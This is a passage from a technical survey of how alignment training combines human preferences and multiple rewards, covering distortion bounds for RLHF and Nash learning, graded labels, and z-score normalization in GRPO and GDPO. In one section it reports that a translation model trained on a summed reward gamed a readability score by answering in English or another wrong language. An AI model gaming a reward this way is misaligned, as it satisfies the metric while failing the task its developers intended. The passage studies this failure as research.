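Cardinal DPO was less accurate than ordinary DPO on style and somewhat more accurate on substance, as the argument predicts. But both models were close to chance on the unweighted measure, and both lost more than 94% of their Arena-Hard comparisons. The results also depended heavily on the strength of the KL penalty. With $\beta = 0.01$, cardinal DPO ranked 65% of pairs correctly and ordinary DPO 50%, but with $\beta = 0.25$ both ranked only 34% correctly. Only the three-prompt test came with standard errors.

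The payment method also has weaknesses. Annotators named amounts but never paid them, although Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research in which stated and actual payments were fairly similar. The method also assumes that utility is linear in money, so that five dollars is worth exactly five times as much to an annotator as one dollar. To put annotators on one scale, the researchers divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation, which removes differences in wealth but also real differences in how much people care. Some annotators gave values relative to a reference improvement instead of dollar amounts. On a small shared set of pairs, annotators agreed only about 67% of the time. Payments also don't solve the problem of hidden flaws, because an annotator who overlooks a dangerous dose will offer nothing to correct it.

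Orderings were enough for the two methods to agree in 353 of the 401 three-prompt trials. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers every possible preference but does not establish how often orderings lead to a bad choice or how bad the choice is.

### How large can the loss be?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate the largest possible loss when users disagree. They consider one prompt and a population of users who each value every response between 0 and 1. Distortion is a worst-case ratio:

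$$\text{distortion} = \max_{\text{populations}} \frac{\text{average utility of the best feasible policy}}{\text{average utility of the policy that the method produces}},$$

where the method sees an unlimited number of comparisons. A distortion of 1 means no loss. A distortion of 2 means that, for some population, users get only half the average utility they could have had.

If users always chose the response they valued more, comparisons would hold no information about how strongly they preferred it, and the distortion would grow without limit as the number of responses increased. Gölz and colleagues instead assume that each user follows a personal Bradley–Terry model with random error of scale $s$, which makes the reliability of users' choices $\kappa = 1/s$. With $\kappa = 5$, a user who values one response at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 99.3% of the time.

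Many repeated choices by one user would reveal that user's utilities, and the loss would disappear. Developers usually get only a few choices from each of many users, so the win rates mix different people's preferences. Gölz and colleagues prove that when each user makes one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}.$$

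This is 1.08 for $\kappa = 1$, 2.53 for $\kappa = 5$ and 5.00 for $\kappa = 10$. The loss grows as users become more reliable, because a reliable user chooses the better response almost every time whether the difference is moderate or large.

The proof uses a small minority with a lot at stake. Suppose $\kappa = 5$ and about 2.5% of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0. The remaining users value A at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The minority's gap is 100 times the majority's, but it moves the chance of choosing A only about 39 times as far from 50% because the logistic curve flattens. The two groups' votes cancel, and every pair of responses splits evenly. A's average utility is about 0.025 and each other response's is about 0.010, but this difference does not show up in the comparisons.

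### Standard RLHF and Nash learning

Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits one Bradley–Terry reward model and then trains a policy on it, has higher distortion than this minimum. With no limit on the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy, RLHF's distortion is at most $D(\kappa)^2$, and for large $\kappa$ it is at least about $\kappa$, which is twice the minimum. With a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in $\kappa$. DPO has the same distortion in this analysis.

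The exponential case involves three responses, and a numerical version can use $\kappa = 10$. Suppose 99.97% of users value A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1, while the other 0.03% value B at 1 and A and C at 0. C appears about 22,000 times as often as A or B in the comparison data, but the starting policy almost never produces C, and the KL limit prevents training from changing that. Training can therefore choose only between A and B. Both nearly always lose to C, but B beats C 3.5 times in 10,000 and A only 2.7 times, because of the 0.03% of users who prefer B. B gets the higher reward score, so the policy moves to B, although A's average utility is more than 300 times higher.

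This example requires comparison data very different from the policy's responses. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can perform when the two match.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids the problem by using the estimated probability that one response beats another instead of a single score for each response. It looks for a policy that no other feasible policy beats more than half the time. In Xing's example of hidden differences, where the Bradley–Terry fit placed B above A, Nash learning without a KL limit would choose A, which beats both alternatives.

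Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has a distortion of exactly $D(\kappa)$, the lowest possible, whatever the comparison data, starting policy or KL limit. Let $U_N$ be the average utility of the Nash policy and $U^*$ that of the best feasible policy. The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with the best policy. For utilities between 0 and 1, the Nash policy's win rate $p$ also satisfies

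$$p - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \kappa\left(\tfrac14 U_N - \ell\, U^*\right), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\kappa) - \tfrac12}{\kappa}.$$

Since $p$ is at least one half, the right side cannot be negative, so $U^*/U_N \le 1/(4\ell) = D(\kappa)$. Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee also holds with a KL penalty instead of a fixed limit, provided the benchmark is the best policy no further from the starting point than the Nash policy.

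*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) questions whether Nash learning suits the fine-tuning of language models, since it optimizes against an adversarial opponent and is therefore more pessimistic than training on a reward. Distortion is also a worst-case measure, so a lower bound on it does not mean that Nash learning gives higher average utility for typical users.

A chatbot that knows something about its users can also give different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) use this to extend the guarantee to groups in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. Their method learns a single policy that takes a user's group memberships into account and achieves the bound $D(\kappa)$ for every group at once, even when the groups overlap. It still needs only one comparison per user, and the data required grows only logarithmically with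 the number of groups, though the method needs more data overall when groups are small.

The guarantee improves when members of a group want the same thing. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response and the KL limit allows the policy to choose it, the group's distortion approaches 1. Orderings are then enough, because the group has no conflict that would require comparing preference strengths. In the college-admissions example, a chatbot that knew which students needed the Pell Grant could mention it to them without weighing their gain against the mild annoyance of everyone else. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the original lower bound still applies.

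Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and used held-out ratings to measure utility. With the method, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning, so it got about 93% of the utility of its best fixed policy, up from 78%. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among a language model's possible responses.

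### Graded labels

Graded labels such as "slightly better", "much better" or "about equal" hold more information than a binary choice, but they are still ordinal because nothing fixes the distance between "slightly" and "much".

*Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two policies, one on abortion and one on traffic, that each have 60% approval. A finer scale could show that opinions on abortion cluster at the extremes while opinions on traffic are mild. The researchers asked 39 people in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, to be answered on an 11-point scale. They predicted the answers of about half the group from those of the others, either by averaging or with a trained model. When they reduced the answers to two options, the trained model needed almost as many people as averaging did for the same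 accuracy. With five options it needed about 44% fewer, and with all eleven about 54% fewer. The questions were about attitudes, so the reductions may differ for comparisons of chatbot responses.

We can treat each graded label as the probability that the preferred response is better. Suppose "significantly better" stands for 0.95, "slightly better" for 0.75 and a tie for 0.5. The Bradley–Terry loss is then lowest at reward gaps of 2.9, 1.1 and 0, so even a single comparison gives a finite target.

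*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) treats graded labels for a pair of responses as valid when they equal, on average, the share of people who prefer the first response. The paper proves that, under this condition, finer labels lower a standard bound on how badly a reward model can overfit. In its experiments, finer labels produced better reward models on data both similar to and different from the training data, and including some ties helped further. However, another reward model supplied the labels, so the experiments do not show whether people's grades meet the condition. Even if they did, the grades would reflect only the share of people who prefer each response.

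The probabilities 0.95 and 0.75 are a designer's choice, as were the margins in Llama 2. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the corresponding quantities from data. Their reward model has a set of thresholds $\zeta_k$, and for a reward gap $d$ it assumes

$$P(\text{label at or below grade } k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - d).$$

If annotators rarely use "significantly better", training raises that label's threshold, so only a large reward gap makes the label likely. The unit of reward remains arbitrary. When the model places every training pair in the correct grade, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by any number above 1 lowers the loss further, so the researchers penalize large thresholds to stop the scale from growing indefinitely.

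They trained three language models on two datasets with seven grades and tested them on two benchmarks. Their main method had the highest average accuracy in 7 of the 12 combinations, ahead of methods with hand-picked margins, weights or probabilities. On RewardBench, it reached 84.3% for a Llama model trained on HelpSteer2, compared with 80.2% for the best hand-tuned method. For a Zephyr model trained on the same data, it reached 76.8%, compared with 80.7%.

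A separate test measured what graded labels add to binary ones. The Llama model made 433 ranking errors on RewardBench with ordinary Bradley–Terry training and 282 with the new method, 35% fewer. Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the average score gap in favour of the wrong response, when the model made an error, fell by 87%, from 3.83 to 0.50. But the two models' raw scores are in different units, and the penalty on thresholds keeps the new model's scores small. A fair comparison would first divide each model's errors by its typical score gap.

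The learned thresholds did help the model predict preference strength. On 448 held-out pairs, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. The researchers also fitted thresholds to the frozen scores of models already trained with the hand-tuned methods. The best of these came within one grade 48.7% of the time, which suggests that developers cannot easily recover the grades from a finished reward model.

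Afsharrad and colleagues also moved every training label up or down by one grade at random, which can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse a preference. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 84.6%, about the same as the 84.3% with clean labels. They take this as evidence of robustness, but it also suggests that exact grades contribute little to accuracy on a benchmark that tests only which response scores higher. Such a benchmark therefore cannot establish whether a model's reward gaps are right.

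Grades for a pair also don't show whether both responses are poor. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a reward model that predicts a probability for each of several ordered ratings of a single response. The paper also adds the labels "good", "normal" and "bad" to the training data. These labels changed average accuracy on four benchmarks by between −0.3 and +0.7 percentage points, depending on model size.

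## What happens when rewards on different scales are added?

In a weighted sum, a signal's influence depends on how much its scores vary as well as on its weight. Adding the three scores in the running example with equal weights gives A 14, B 12.6, C 10.8 and D 6.8, so A wins. Helpfulness has the most influence because its scores span 7 points, while the safety scores span only 1.8. If the developer doubled either the weight on safety or every safety score, B would win with 13.2 to A's 13.

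### Spread and effective weight

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive how closely each reward tracks the total. For rewards $r_1,\dots,r_K$ with equal weights, the correlation between $r_i$ and the GRPO advantage is

$$\rho_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j\neq i}\operatorname{Cov}(r_i,r_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_{\text{total}}},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of $r_i$ and $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ that of the sum. If the rewards are uncorrelated, this reduces to $\sigma_i/\sigma_{\text{total}}$, or $w_i\sigma_i/\sigma_{\text{total}}$ with weights. The effective weight is then the product of the stated weight and the spread.

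In the running example, the correlations with the total are 0.81 for helpfulness, 0.59 for the judge and −0.18 for safety. Safety has a positive weight, yet responses with higher totals tend to be slightly less safe. This is because helpfulness varies most and is negatively correlated with safety in this group, so it outweighs safety's small contribution to the total.

Ichihara and colleagues trained small language models to translate English into Japanese using two rewards, a learned measure of translation accuracy called BLEURT and a readability score that favours easy Japanese. When they trained a Llama model with GRPO on the plain sum of the rewards, its readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, but its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model had learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by answering in English. When the researchers converted each reward to z-scores before adding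 them, readability reached 0.69 and accuracy 0.66. GPT-4o-mini preferred these translations to the untrained model's 68.8% of the time, while it preferred the translations from plain-sum training to the untrained model's 35.6% of the time.

A second experiment shows that unequal spread did most of this harm by letting training exploit a flaw in the readability score. In translation into Chinese, 68.7% of the Llama model's outputs after training on the plain sum were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% after training on separate z-scores. When the researchers added a large penalty for outputs in the wrong language, these shares fell to 1.2% and 0.6%, and the preference rates were close, at 71.5% and 74.0%.

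### Standardizing each signal before adding

Converting each column of the running example to z-scores changes the winner:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Judge | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.67 | −1.47 | −0.45 | −0.25 |
| B | −0.19 | 0.77 | 1.34 | 1.93 |
| C | −0.56 | 1.05 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| D | −0.93 | −0.35 | −1.34 | −2.62 |

B now wins and A comes third. Subtracting each signal's mean does not affect this order, but dividing by its standard deviation does. The division is equivalent to weighting helpfulness by 0.37, safety by 1.40 and the judge by 0.89, the reciprocals of the three standard deviations. A point of safety is therefore worth nearly four points of helpfulness. Nobody chose this ratio, which follows from the spread of scores across four responses.

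Equal spread also doesn't guarantee equal influence. For $K$ uncorrelated rewards, each z-score has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the total, or 0.58 for three. In the running example, the correlations are 0.17 for helpfulness, 0.55 for safety and 0.98 for the judge. The judge and safety scores are positively correlated, so they reinforce each other, while the helpfulness and safety scores are negatively correlated and partly cancel. Adding a second, similar judge would further increase the influence of the judge and safety scores without changing any weight.

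Two opposed rewards can cancel almost completely. Ichihara and colleagues trained a Llama model on a reward model that tends to score long answers higher, together with a reward for staying near a reference length. When each reward was converted to z-scores separately, the reward model's score moved from 5.26 to 5.28 and the length reward stayed at 0.42. They regard staying close to the starting model as the right result when both rewards matter, but it also means that the training achieved very little.

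### How z-scores limit severity

Suppose A's safety score falls from −1 to −10. A's raw sum drops from 14 to 5, which puts A last. Its sum of z-scores drops only from −0.25 to −0.50, and A stays in third place. The low score raises the standard deviation of the safety scores from 0.71 to 4.52, so each point of safety now adds about a sixth as much to the sum of z-scores as it did before.

No safety score, however low, would change this outcome. If one response in a group of $G$ deviates from the mean by $d$, the other deviations must add up to $-d$, and their squares must add up to at least $d^2/(G-1)$. The variance is therefore at least

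$$\frac{1}{G}\left(d^2 + \frac{d^2}{G-1}\right) = \frac{d^2}{G-1},$$

which means that no z-score can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$ in size. For four responses the limit is 1.73, so A's total can never fall below about −0.51. The extreme score also hides differences among the other responses. B's safety advantage over D shrinks from 1.12 to 0.18, although neither response has changed.

With pass-or-fail rewards, frequency replaces severity entirely. If a share $p$ of the group fails, each failure gets a z-score of

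$$-\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

If one response in a group of eight fails, it gets −2.65. If four fail, each gets −1, and if seven fail, each gets −0.38. These numbers are the same whether a failure means a missing heading or a fatal drug dose, and whether the developer scores it 0 or −100. A dangerous mistake that most responses make is therefore penalized less per response than a trivial mistake that only one makes.

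If all eight answers fail, the advantage is zero, just as it is when all eight pass. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) found this loss of signal in 28–45% of training batches on mathematics problems. They add a few artificial rewards to such a group before computing the mean and standard deviation. With one artificial reward added to a group of eight, every real answer gets an advantage of 0.35 if all were correct and −0.35 if all were wrong. The advantages then distinguish uniform success from uniform failure, and the method raised accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points.

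### Where to take the mean and the standard deviation

Developers can compute these statistics over the group, the batch (all the prompts in a training step) or a whole dataset. They can normalize before or after adding the rewards, and they can subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The next table applies four of these choices to the running example with A's safety score at −10. The last row keeps the means and standard deviations of the original four responses to represent fixed statistics from a dataset.

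| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add, then subtract the group mean (Dr. GRPO) | −3.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Add, then take the group z-score (GRPO) | −1.25 | 1.25 | 0.66 | −0.66 |
| Take group z-scores, then add | −0.50 | 1.78 | 0.55 | −1.83 |
| Use fixed statistics, then add | −12.9 | 1.93 | 0.94 | −2.62 |

Normalizing after the addition only shifts and rescales the totals for a prompt's responses, so it preserves their order and any imbalance between the signals. Normalizing before the addition changes the signals' relative weights, and using group statistics makes those weights vary by prompt. Such variation conflicts with Whitfill and Slocum's result that a developer's preferences require one common multiplier across prompts.

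Normalizing each reward with a fixed mean and standard deviation balances the signals and still lets a severe failure count as severe. Ichihara and colleagues tested this by measuring those statistics once, on an older translation dataset. The fixed version did almost as well as group z-scores, and neither led to the readability exploit. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalizing within each group. However, the fixed statistics must be measured separately beforehand, and they warn that differences between text domains can make learning unstable.

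Batch statistics adapt as the policy changes, but they can cause problems with learned reward models. The level of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary on each prompt, so subtracting the batch mean would leave meaningless differences between prompts in the advantages. A developer can avoid this by subtracting the mean for each prompt's group of responses, then dividing by the batch standard deviation.

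### GDPO step by step

*GDPO*, which NVIDIA researchers published in January 2026, builds a training method of the same name on separate z-scores. The method works as follows:

1. Sample a group of responses to each prompt and score every response on every reward.
2. Convert each reward to z-scores within the group.
3. Multiply the z-scores by the developer's weights and add them.
4. Subtract the mean of these totals over the batch and divide by their standard deviation over the batch.

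The second step is the same as in MO-GRPO. The fourth step keeps the advantages from growing as developers add more rewards, and some runs without it failed to converge.

The paper motivates the method with two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards. Suppose the first response fails both checks. If the second passes one check, the totals are 0 and 1, and if it passes both, they are 0 and 2. GRPO standardizes the totals and gives advantages of −1 and 1 in both cases, so passing two checks earns no more than passing one. GDPO, before its batch step, gives −1 and 1 in the first case and −2 and 2 in the second. (The paper's own figures are 0.71 and 1.41, because it divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when computing the standard deviation.)

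The researchers compared the two methods on tool calling, mathematics and coding. The tool-calling rewards covered correct calls and correct format. In mathematics, the model had to answer correctly within 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text), and the coding runs used two or three rewards. Some of the results were:

| Test | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model: accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
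| The same: correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B: accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| The same: answers over the length limit | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| CodeContests, two rewards: tests passed | 63.2% | 65.8% |
| CodeContests, three rewards: tests passed | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| The same: programs that fail to run | 3.9% | 2.5% |

Across three models and five mathematics benchmarks, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and tied in one. GDPO scored higher on AIME with DeepSeek-R1-1.5B mainly because GRPO training reduced the model's accuracy. Before training, the model scored 29.8%, and 91.5% of its answers exceeded the length limit. GDPO shortened the answers while roughly preserving that accuracy.

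### Making an easy reward conditional on a harder one

In the mathematics runs, models trained with either method learned to write short answers within about 100 steps, and correctness fell at first. The researchers tried to protect correctness by lowering the weight on the length reward. Cutting it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

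Paying the length reward only for correct answers worked better. The following table compares the totals, with a weight of 1 on correctness and $w$ on length:

| Answer | Plain sum | Conditional length reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | $1+w$ | $1+w$ |
| Correct and long | $1$ | $1$ |
| Wrong and short | $w$ | $0$ |
| Wrong and long | $0$ | $0$ |

With $w = 1$, the plain sum gives a short wrong answer the same total as a long correct one. Lowering $w$ fixes that, but when every answer to a hard question is wrong, the short ones still get the highest totals. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels $w$, so the model gets a full-strength push toward brevity however small the weight. The conditional reward gives all these answers 0, so there is no such push. GDPO applies $w$ after the group z-scores, so lowering $w$ does weaken the push, but moderate changes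 to it had little effect in those runs either.

With the conditional reward, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%. Its share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the untrained model's 85.6%. GRPO with the same reward reached 53.3% accuracy and 29.2% overlong answers. Making the length reward conditional also made the effect of changing $w$ more predictable.

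A conditional reward can put correctness ahead of brevity without setting an exchange rate between them, since no amount of brevity can make up for a wrong answer. It needs a meaningful threshold, though. A correctness check supplies one, but a Bradley–Terry safety score does not, because its zero is arbitrary. *BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar condition for image captions, rewarding good writing only when the caption's length is within a set range around that of a reference caption.

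### Are more distinct advantages more faithful?

*GDPO* argues that normalizing each reward separately preserves information because it produces a greater number of distinct advantage values. Ye and colleagues extend the argument to continuous rewards. They prove that GRPO cannot distinguish two responses with the same total reward, even when their individual rewards differ, while separate normalization can.

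A developer who adds rewards has specified that responses with equal totals are equally good, so giving them equal advantages follows the developer's instructions. Consider four responses, where the first has the right format and a wrong answer, the second and third have correct answers in the wrong format, and the fourth fails on both. The first three each have a total of 1, and GRPO gives each an advantage of 0.58. Converting each reward to a z-score before adding gives 0.73 to the well-formatted wrong answer and 0.42 to each correct one, only because the right format was rarer than a correct answer. If two responses had the right format and one had a correct answer, the advantages would switch.

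GDPO also does not make some of the distinctions that the paper attributes to it. In the paper's three-response example, one reward gives 1, 1, 0 and the other gives 0, 0, 1, so every total is 1. The paper states that GDPO would produce nonzero advantages here, but with equal weights it does not, because the two sets of z-scores are exact opposites and add up to zero.

Having more distinct values also does not predict better training. GRPO without division by the standard deviation produces somewhat more distinct values than ordinary GRPO, but in the tool-calling test it produced the correct format 0% of the time, compared with 76.3% for ordinary GRPO. GDPO's gains more likely come from the balance between signals. In that task, the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so correctness could easily dominate the sum.

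That imbalance may have been deliberate. If the designers chose the wider range to make correctness matter more, normalizing each reward separately erases their choice, and they have to restore it with explicit weights. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting can be problematic when objectives differ in priority, such as safety and style, or when reward models differ in reliability.

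*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that a plain sum can also mislead when rewards trade off against each other. Suppose two responses score (1, 0.01) and (0, 1). Their totals, 1.01 and 1, are nearly equal, but GRPO normalizes them to advantages of 1 and −1. Z-scoring each reward separately before adding gives both responses an advantage of 0, because the z-scores cancel.

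Later comparisons of GDPO with the plain sum have had mixed results. In *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), which trains image generators, GDPO improved both a preference score and a checklist score for following the prompt, whereas training on either score alone made the other worse. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* that GDPO achieved the correct format for tool calls 93.8% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the plain sum. In their tests of helpfulness and safety, the plain sum did as well as GDPO or slightly better.

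*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a failure with a similar, separately developed method for a model that searches the web. The method standardized five rewards, including answer quality, grounding in sources and cost. None of its four variants beat a single reward that gave credit for good behaviour only when the answer was correct. Verma blames correlation between the rewards, since thorough searches improve answers but also cost more. The evidence is weak because one variant crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory.

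### Rubrics with unequal gains

Rubric rewards have the same problem inside a single signal. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, study judges that score each criterion by the log-odds of answering "yes" rather than "no". They define a criterion's gain as

$$\Delta_k = \mathbb{E}[D_k \mid \text{satisfied}] - \mathbb{E}[D_k \mid \text{not satisfied}],$$

where $D_k$ is the judge's score on criterion $k$. Satisfying a criterion with weight $w_k$ raises the total by $w_k\Delta_k$ on average. If a judge is decisive about spelling, with a gain of 20, and hesitant about factual accuracy, with a gain of 5, spelling counts four times as much under equal weights. With a Mistral 7B judge, the average gain on one dataset was 22 and the standard deviation about 9.

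Fan and colleagues rescaled every criterion to the same gain, and the rankings got worse, even though they used the true labels, which a developer would not normally have. The share of groups with a completely correct order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the random error in that criterion's scores. If the typical error is 2 points, rescaling to a gain of 1 turns it into 0.1 for a criterion with a gain of 20 and 0.4 for one with a gain of 5. Before rescaling, the criteria that the judge could not assess well had smaller gains and therefore less influence.

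Their own method limits extreme scores and leaves the rest unchanged. For each prompt, it pools all the scores, divides them into a low and a high cluster, and takes the median of each. It then raises any score below the low median to that median, and lowers any score above the high median to that one. If the medians are −10 and 12, a score of 30 becomes 12, while scores of 3 and 5 keep their difference. This prevents one extreme score from outweighing several moderate ones.

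This clipping produced a fully correct order for 77.2% of groups with the Mistral judge. Reducing each score to yes or no produced one for only 31.4%, mainly because it created many ties. Fan and colleagues trained a Mistral model with GRPO on each type of total, using three random seeds for each. The model scored 43.3 on a writing benchmark before training, 45.8 after training on raw scores and 52.2 after training on clipped ones.

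The ranking tests define the better response as the one that satisfies more criteria, so a trivial criterion counts as much as a vital one. The tests therefore cannot show whether importance weights work as intended. The researchers nevertheless conclude that using importance directly as a weight is unreliable, because weights supplied by the benchmark's designers lowered ranking accuracy in four of ten settings.

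### Weights that change during training

Separate z-scores can also magnify noise once a model has mastered one of its goals. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, illustrate this with groups of four responses. In one version of the problem, all four responses have nearly mastered the first reward and only one has made progress on the second:

| Response | First reward | Second reward | Raw sum | Sum of z-scores |
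|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.40 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | −0.58 |

The raw sum favours the first response, the only one in which something new was learned. Z-scoring increases a difference of 0.05 on the first reward to 1.41 and favours the second response. Raw sums also fail when the progress is as small as the noise. If the second reward were 0.04 instead of 0.50, both methods would favour the second response.

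He and colleagues weight each reward by its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) and recompute the weights for every batch. A reward on which nearly all responses score alike gets little weight. This raised GRPO's accuracy on a tool-calling benchmark from 32.6% to 33.5% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and GDPO's from 35.6% to 36.6% with a 3-billion-parameter model. On the larger model, GDPO without these weights did worse than GRPO, which scored 36.3%. The differences are small, and the researchers repeated the evaluation four times but did not report repeated training runs.

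The coefficient of variation needs a meaningful zero, which is why Stevens did not allow it on interval scales. For scores of 1, 2 and 3 it is 0.41, and adding 10 to each score reduces it to 0.07. He et al. acknowledge that such shifts change the measure and suggest treating learned reward models differently.

A reward can also vary little because failures are rare, even when those failures are important. Suppose 99% of responses pass a safety check and 50% pass a helpfulness check. The coefficients are 0.10 and 1, so safety gets about 9% of the total weight. A single safety failure in a group of eight would get −2.65 under equal weights but only about −0.48 under this scheme. He and colleagues let developers multiply in fixed priority weights, which could make up for this if the developer anticipates it.

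### Combining policies instead of rewards

Liang and colleagues train a separate policy for each reward and combine the policies when the model generates text. All of them share one network, and a different learned prefix selects each policy. A further policy learns the failures, meaning responses that do badly on any of the rewards. To choose the next token, the method adds the policies' scores for each candidate token:

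$$z = \sum_k \alpha_k z_k - \gamma z_-, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k - \gamma = 1,$$

where $z_k$ comes from the policy for reward $k$, $z_-$ comes from the failure policy, and $\alpha_k$ and $\gamma$ are weights.

On science questions, this method had an overall score of 62.7 with DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, compared with 45.0 for GDPO. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, it scored only slightly higher than the plain sum, 69.3 to 68.7. Developers can also change the weights without retraining. In a test with three rewards, raising one weight to 0.55 and setting the others to 0.25 gave the best result on the favoured measure each time. The method requires more computation, and the amount grows with the number of policies.

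The method postpones the choice of exchange rates but still requires one. By the closed-form solution for a KL penalty, the best policy for reward $r_k$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r_k/\beta)$. Multiplying such policies together, each raised to the power $\alpha_k$, gives

$$\prod_k \big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r_k/\beta}\big]^{\alpha_k} = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\sum_k \alpha_k}\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_k \alpha_k r_k\Big),$$

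which contains the same weighted sum of rewards as before. Doubling the scale of one reward still doubles its influence, unless the developer normalizes it first, as Liang and colleagues do with group z-scores. The practical difference is that a developer can try several sets of weights on a finished model and compare the responses before choosing one.

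## Can preference strengths be turned into probabilities before they are combined?

Instead of adding raw scores, developers can first convert each score into the chance that the response would beat a reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this chance is

$$p = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big),$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the reference response's score. The subtraction removes the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. The result still holds cardinal information, since a 90% chance differs from a 60% chance, but no score can raise it above 100%.

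Probabilities give separate signals a common meaning. A value of 0.9 from either a helpfulness model or a safety model means that nine in ten annotators would pick the response over the reference. But the value measures how often annotators would prefer the response, not how important that preference is.

### A reward for good responses

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a reward from this chance. They start from the goal of producing only responses that are "good", and write $G=1$ when a response is good. By Bayes' rule, the good responses among those of the starting policy have the distribution

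$$\pi(y\mid x, G=1) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,P(G=1\mid x,y).$$

Raising the last factor to the power $1/\beta$ lets developers choose how strongly to favour good responses. The result matches the closed-form solution for a KL penalty when the reward $u$ is the logarithm of the chance that the response is good. If "good" means that annotators would prefer the response to the reference, the reward is

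$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

Wang and colleagues call this the log-sigmoid-centered transformation. A response 5 points below the reference gets about −5.01, while one 5 points above gets about −0.01. Improving a poor response therefore raises the transformed reward nearly as much as it raises the raw score, while improving a very good one barely changes it.

Wang and colleagues' first example compares two responses that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With raw scores and $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds of the better response over the other by about 10. With transformed scores, the factor is only $0.999/0.99$, or about 1.01. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 widens the gap, with factors of about 11 billion for raw scores and 1.09 for transformed scores. They doubt that a reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart, so the raw scores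 would cause an enormous shift in response to noise.

The transformation keeps the order of responses to each prompt, so it doesn't change which response best-of-N sampling picks when there is a single signal. It does affect the results of training with a KL penalty and of adding several signals.

### When a sum means "and"

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying chances:

$$\sum_k \log p_k = \log \prod_k p_k.$$

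If the judgments on different properties are independent, the product of their probabilities is the probability that a response is good on all of them, so adding the log probabilities acts as a logical AND.

In the paper's second example, one response beats the reference 90% of the time on each of two properties. Another beats it 45% of the time on one property and 99% on the other. Their raw scores, measured from the reference, have the same sum ($2.20 + 2.20 = -0.20 + 4.60$). The products of their probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so with $\beta = 1$ the transformed sum favours the balanced response by about 1.8 to 1.

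The same thing happens in the running example. The table below assumes a reference response that scores 3 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. It omits the judge because points on the judge's scale have no defined conversion to win rates.

| Response | Beats reference on helpfulness | Beats reference on safety | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.8% | 26.9% | 26.8% |
| B | 73.1% | 64.6% | 47.2% |
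| C | 50.0% | 69.0% | 34.5% |
| D | 26.9% | 45.0% | 12.1% |

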